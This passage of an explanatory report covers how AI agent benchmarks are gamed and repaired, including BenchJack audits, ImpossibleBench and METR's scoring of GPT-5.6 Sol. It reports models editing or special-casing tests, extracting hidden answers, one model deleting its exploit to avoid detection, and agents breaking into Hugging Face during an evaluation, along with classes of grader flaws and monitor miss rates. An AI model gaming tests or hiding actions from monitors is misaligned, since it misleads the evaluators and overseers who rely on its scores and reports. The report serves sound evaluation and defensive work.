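| KernelBench | Random tests vary the input's values but not its shape or memory layout | Scores about 31 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | 13 of 46 tasks broke when live websites changed | One agent's score 28 points too low |

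The KernelBench and OSWorld figures come from real agents' work, so they show the error in actual scores, while the τ-bench and SWE-Lancer figures show only the score an agent could get by exploiting the flaw.

The team also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into web applications. For one type of attack, the grader looked for a command in a log without checking that the command had run, which inflated performance by 32.5 points. Agents also kept succeeding at one kind of attack in trial runs, which led the team to discover that the agents could reach a server that should have been closed to them. Closing it lowered success rates by 10 points. Unexpected successes in a pilot are therefore worth investigating as closely as unexpected failures.

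### Attacking benchmarks with a program

Someone has to repeat a checklist for every new benchmark and every revision. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates this with BenchJack, a program that guides a coding agent through an audit. The agent sets up the benchmark and maps each point where the grader handles something a tested model can influence. It then searches for eight classes of flaw, partly using standard code-scanning tools, and records where each flaw is and how serious it looks. Finally, it writes an attack meant to score as high as possible without doing the tasks, runs it, and keeps improving it.

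BenchJack's attack can use only information that a tested model could observe and actions it could take during the test. It must go through the benchmark's official entry point with a default or minimal agent, and it can't alter the benchmark beforehand. But BenchJack designs the attack after reading the benchmark's code, which a model under test may never see. A successful attack therefore shows that permitted actions can lead to a high score, not that a model would discover them.

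Wang and colleagues used BenchJack to audit ten benchmarks with about 8,600 tasks in total, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and OSWorld. BenchJack reported 219 flaws and achieved near-perfect scores on every benchmark except AgentBench, where it scored below 90% because the tasks are too varied for one attack to work on all of them. The number of flaws is a poor guide to how exploitable a benchmark is, because most flaws affected either a single task, which barely changes the score, or every task, which can raise it to 100%.

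In April 2026, members of the team described similar results from an audit of eight benchmarks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that their attacks scored 100% on five benchmarks and roughly 100% on a sixth, without solving a task. They scored about 98% on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, in which models operate a desktop computer. OSWorld is also one of the nine benchmarks on which BenchJack came close to 100%, so the 73% reflects the strength of one attack rather than the highest score an attacker could reach.

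### Repairing the flaws

The table pairs BenchJack's eight classes of flaw with repairs based on the two checklists and ordinary security practice. The last column gives the number of benchmarks, out of ten, in which the flaw was a main reason the attack worked. Some benchmarks had two such flaws.

| Flaw | Repair | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---:|
| Agent and grader share an environment | Grade in a separate, clean environment that the agent can't reach | 4 |
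| Agent can reach the answers | Keep solutions and hidden tests off the agent's machine and off any site it can open | 2 |
| Grader runs material supplied by the agent | Treat submissions as data, and run any necessary code in a sealed container | 2 |
| Answers can contain instructions to a judge | Separate the answer clearly from the judge's prompt, and test the judge with hostile answers | 0 |
| Loose string matching | Require a fixed format, and reject extra or contradictory answers | 1 |
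| Gaps in the grading logic | Check everything a real solution would change, and confirm that empty and wrong submissions fail | 1 |
| Grader trusts results that the agent can alter | Calculate results outside the agent's control, with a strict validator | 4 |
| Agent has too many permissions | Grant only the access that the task needs | 0 |

A strict validator may also reject correct work. Zhu and colleagues' checklist therefore recommends an automatic solver that completes each task properly, to show that an agent can pass without gaming the benchmark. Running this solver alongside an agent that does nothing takes little effort and tests whether the validator rejects correct work or accepts missing work.

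Wang and colleagues had a second coding agent repair the flaws that BenchJack had exploited. After one round of repairs, the original attacks hardly worked. But when BenchJack designed new attacks on the repaired versions, the share of tasks it could pass fell by more than half on only four benchmarks, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly vulnerable. A repair that stops a known attack may therefore give very little protection against new ones.

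With up to three rounds of repair, the share fell below 10% on those four benchmarks and to zero on two of them, WebArena and OSWorld, meaning that BenchJack found no further attack. The attacking and repairing agents both ran on Claude Code, so they may miss the same flaws. The four benchmarks had also responded best to the first repair, which Wang and colleagues attribute to their strong isolation and structured output. They conclude that riskier designs, such as running the agent and the grader in one process, need to be redesigned rather than patched.

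### Tests that no honest answer can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often ordinary models take a shortcut when one is available. It used a language model to change the tests for programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench so that they contradicted the written task. The one-off version changes a single expected result, so that if f(2) should be 4, for example, the test requires 5. The conflicting version requires both 4 and 5.

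The main prompts told models to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was faulty. Any pass counts as cheating, so the ideal score is 0%. The researchers confirmed that neither the human developers' fix nor an empty patch passed the altered SWE-bench tests, which left 349 tasks in each version. Another 103 tasks came from LiveCodeBench, but these had no reference solutions to check them against. Models could read and edit the tests and had up to ten submissions.

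GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the average for all eight models was 38%, and the rates for three of them depended on the set-up:

| Conflicting SWE-bench tasks | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Strict instructions | 54% | 49% | 50% |
| Looser instructions | 66% | — | 55% |
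| Option to stop and ask for a person | 9% | 12% | Much smaller drop |

Instructions had an even larger effect on LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5's pass rate on the conflicting tasks ranged from 92% down to 1% depending on the prompt. One of the loose prompts told models to pass all the tests, so they could not obey every instruction, and a high pass rate under that prompt is weak evidence of a tendency to cheat. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing but also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them without lowering those scores, but models could still write code that treated the test cases specially.

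Some passes on the one-off SWE-bench tasks are not clearly violations. OpenAI's audit found tests in SWE-bench Verified that enforce details missing from the task description. If a one-off change alters one of those details, the new test contradicts the human fix but not the description, so a model that follows the visible test breaks no rule. Checking the new test against the human fix wouldn't reveal this. The problem might partly explain why GPT-5's pass rate was higher on the one-off SWE-bench tasks than on the conflicting ones, although a single wrong value is also easier to accommodate. The conflicting tasks provide better evidence of violations because their tests require different outputs for the same input, such as 4 and 5, and no normal function can return both.

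More capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. All eight models came out in 2025, so their rates may not apply to newer models. The tasks were also impossible to pass honestly, so these rates don't measure how often models cheat on tasks they could solve.

### Cheating in ordinary evaluations

Models also game ordinary benchmarks. Wang and colleagues recount that IQuest-Coder-V1 had a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench but had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' commit histories. Without those answers it would have scored about 61%, though it might have solved some of those tasks without copying. They also cite METR's finding that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gamed the grading in more than 30% of runs. Buntz reports that the rate reached 100% on certain tasks where the model could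 see the scoring function.

The clearest recent case is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June 2026. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In some runs, Sol extracted information about hidden tests or the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same harness, and the result depended almost entirely on how it scored those runs:

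| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | — |

When a model cheats on a task, the run doesn't show whether it could have completed the task honestly, so scoring the run as either a success or a failure requires an assumption. Excluding such runs avoids this, but it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

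The estimates differ so much partly because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. If each doubling of task length lowers a model's success rate by 5 percentage points, a scoring method that adds 20 points moves the 50% mark by four doublings, which makes the horizon 16 times as long.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded, mainly from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, that Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models at software and research tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* places the 11.3-hour estimate roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, but that ranking holds only under METR's usual rule. The best remedy would be to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks. Until then, reporting all three estimates is much more informative than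 reporting only one.

Gaming can also spread beyond the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the scorer worked, not stealing the answers.

### Testing many versions in private

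Developers can also game a leaderboard even when the model doesn't cheat. On Chatbot Arena, a site run by LMArena, users write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could test many versions in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

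Choosing the best of several noisy scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. If each score has a standard error s, the expected inflation is:

| Versions tested | 2 | 10 | 27 | 50 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Expected inflation of the best score | 0.56s | 1.54s | 2.0s | 2.25s |

Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model on LMArena's leaderboard. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that publishes only its best score benefits from this noise. The copies' margins of error of about 21 points imply a standard error of roughly 11, so the best of 27 identical copies would be overrated by about 20 points.

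The two sides disagree about how large the effect is in practice. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena points out that the simulated gain depends on how widely the versions' scores vary, which Singh and colleagues chose arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which implies a standard error of about 5 points. That error is plausible for 3,000 votes, so the simulated gains are a poor estimate of the effect of luck alone.

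LMArena also argues that the luck disappears as new votes arrive after release. If LMArena pools old and new votes, half of the inflation remains when the two are equal in number. It promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. This is a sensible correction for luck, but counting only votes cast after release would remove the problem entirely.

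Fresh votes can't correct for a version that really is better at winning votes but not at much else. LMArena sees private testing as a way for companies to find their best model, which is reasonable if users get the same model and the votes reflect what they need. The Llama 4 model released to the public was not the one Meta had entered on LMArena. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was a version customised for human preference. LMArena then added the public version to the site. Willison also criticised LMArena's first response to *The Leaderboard Illusion* for not addressing the selective publication of scores.

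Private tests also give companies prompts and votes that they can train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data. When the researchers trained a model with a large share of Arena data, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replies that a gain on this fixed test, which uses a judge, doesn't show that the model would gain as much on the live site. It also says that any developer may test private versions, subject to capacity. Singh and colleagues found no academic laboratory doing so, perhaps because none knew that it could. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on it.

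### Whether exploitable benchmarks have been exploited

Many models probably got their scores on exploitable benchmarks without cheating. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified in 2024, but a model using an attack like BenchJack's would have scored close to 100%. On τ-bench, an agent that did nothing would have scored higher than the agents that scored 35%. A score far below what an attack could achieve is good evidence that the model didn't use that attack, or at least not often.

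This argument gets weaker as scores rise, because a score of 95% could come from skill or from an attack. The argument also doesn't rule out shortcuts on a few tasks, which is how IQuest-Coder-V1 gained up to 20 points. A flaw can also distort scores even when nobody intends to exploit it. For example, an agent that should refuse a τ-bench task passes if it crashes at the start.

It seems wrong to dismiss a published score just because someone has found a way to attack the benchmark, but organisers shouldn't wait for proof of gaming before they repair a flaw. Gaming can quickly become a practical problem, as it did when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR could no longer measure it reliably. For existing scores, the best evidence of whether a model gamed the benchmark usually comes from records of what it did.

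### What transcripts reveal and what they miss

A transcript records a model's actions and sometimes its reasoning. It can show that a model copied an answer or edited a test, which the score alone can't. It can also expose flaws that nobody had thought to look for. But people can't read thousands of long transcripts, so they often rely on another model to flag suspicious ones.

Zhong and colleagues tested two such monitors on runs that had passed impossible tasks. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench. On the more complex SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 caught only 42% to 50%, and Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. Some models had justified a change as necessary for compatibility with older software, and the monitor accepted this even though the change contradicted the task. These monitors are from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The researchers also read some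 passing runs that the monitors had flagged on solvable tasks with visible tests, and most involved real cheating.

If evaluators know a monitor's error rates, they can use the same correction that applies to judges to estimate how much cheating it missed. Suppose a monitor catches 60% of cheating runs, wrongly flags 2% of honest ones, and flags 120 of 1,000 passing runs. The estimated share of cheating runs is (0.12 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02), or about 17%. Of these roughly 172 runs, the monitor would have caught 103 and missed 69. The other 17 flagged runs would be honest. Removing only the flagged runs would leave about 69 false passes in the score.

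The monitor may also be unreliable in ways that are hard to measure. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the three people who investigated the Hugging Face incident relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They considered a manual analysis "completely infeasible" in the time they had. They noticed no specific cases of Sol lying in its analysis, but weren't confident they would have detected any.

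Models may also hide what they do. Wang and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which Mythos Preview deleted its exploit after running it, to avoid detection. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI found and reported it. But METR warned that if future models appear to misbehave much less, they may have learned to evade monitoring. It also considers it good practice that OpenAI doesn't train models on the contents of their reasoning, because such training could teach them to conceal their intentions.

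Evaluators can check how well a monitor detects cheating by mixing some impossible tasks into an ordinary test. Any pass on those tasks is probably cheating, so the share of these passes that the monitor flags estimates its detection rate for the current model. A few dozen passes would be enough to reveal a monitor that misses half of them. The estimate would cover only the kinds of cheating that those tasks provoke, so people also need to read a random sample of the passes that the monitor didn't flag.
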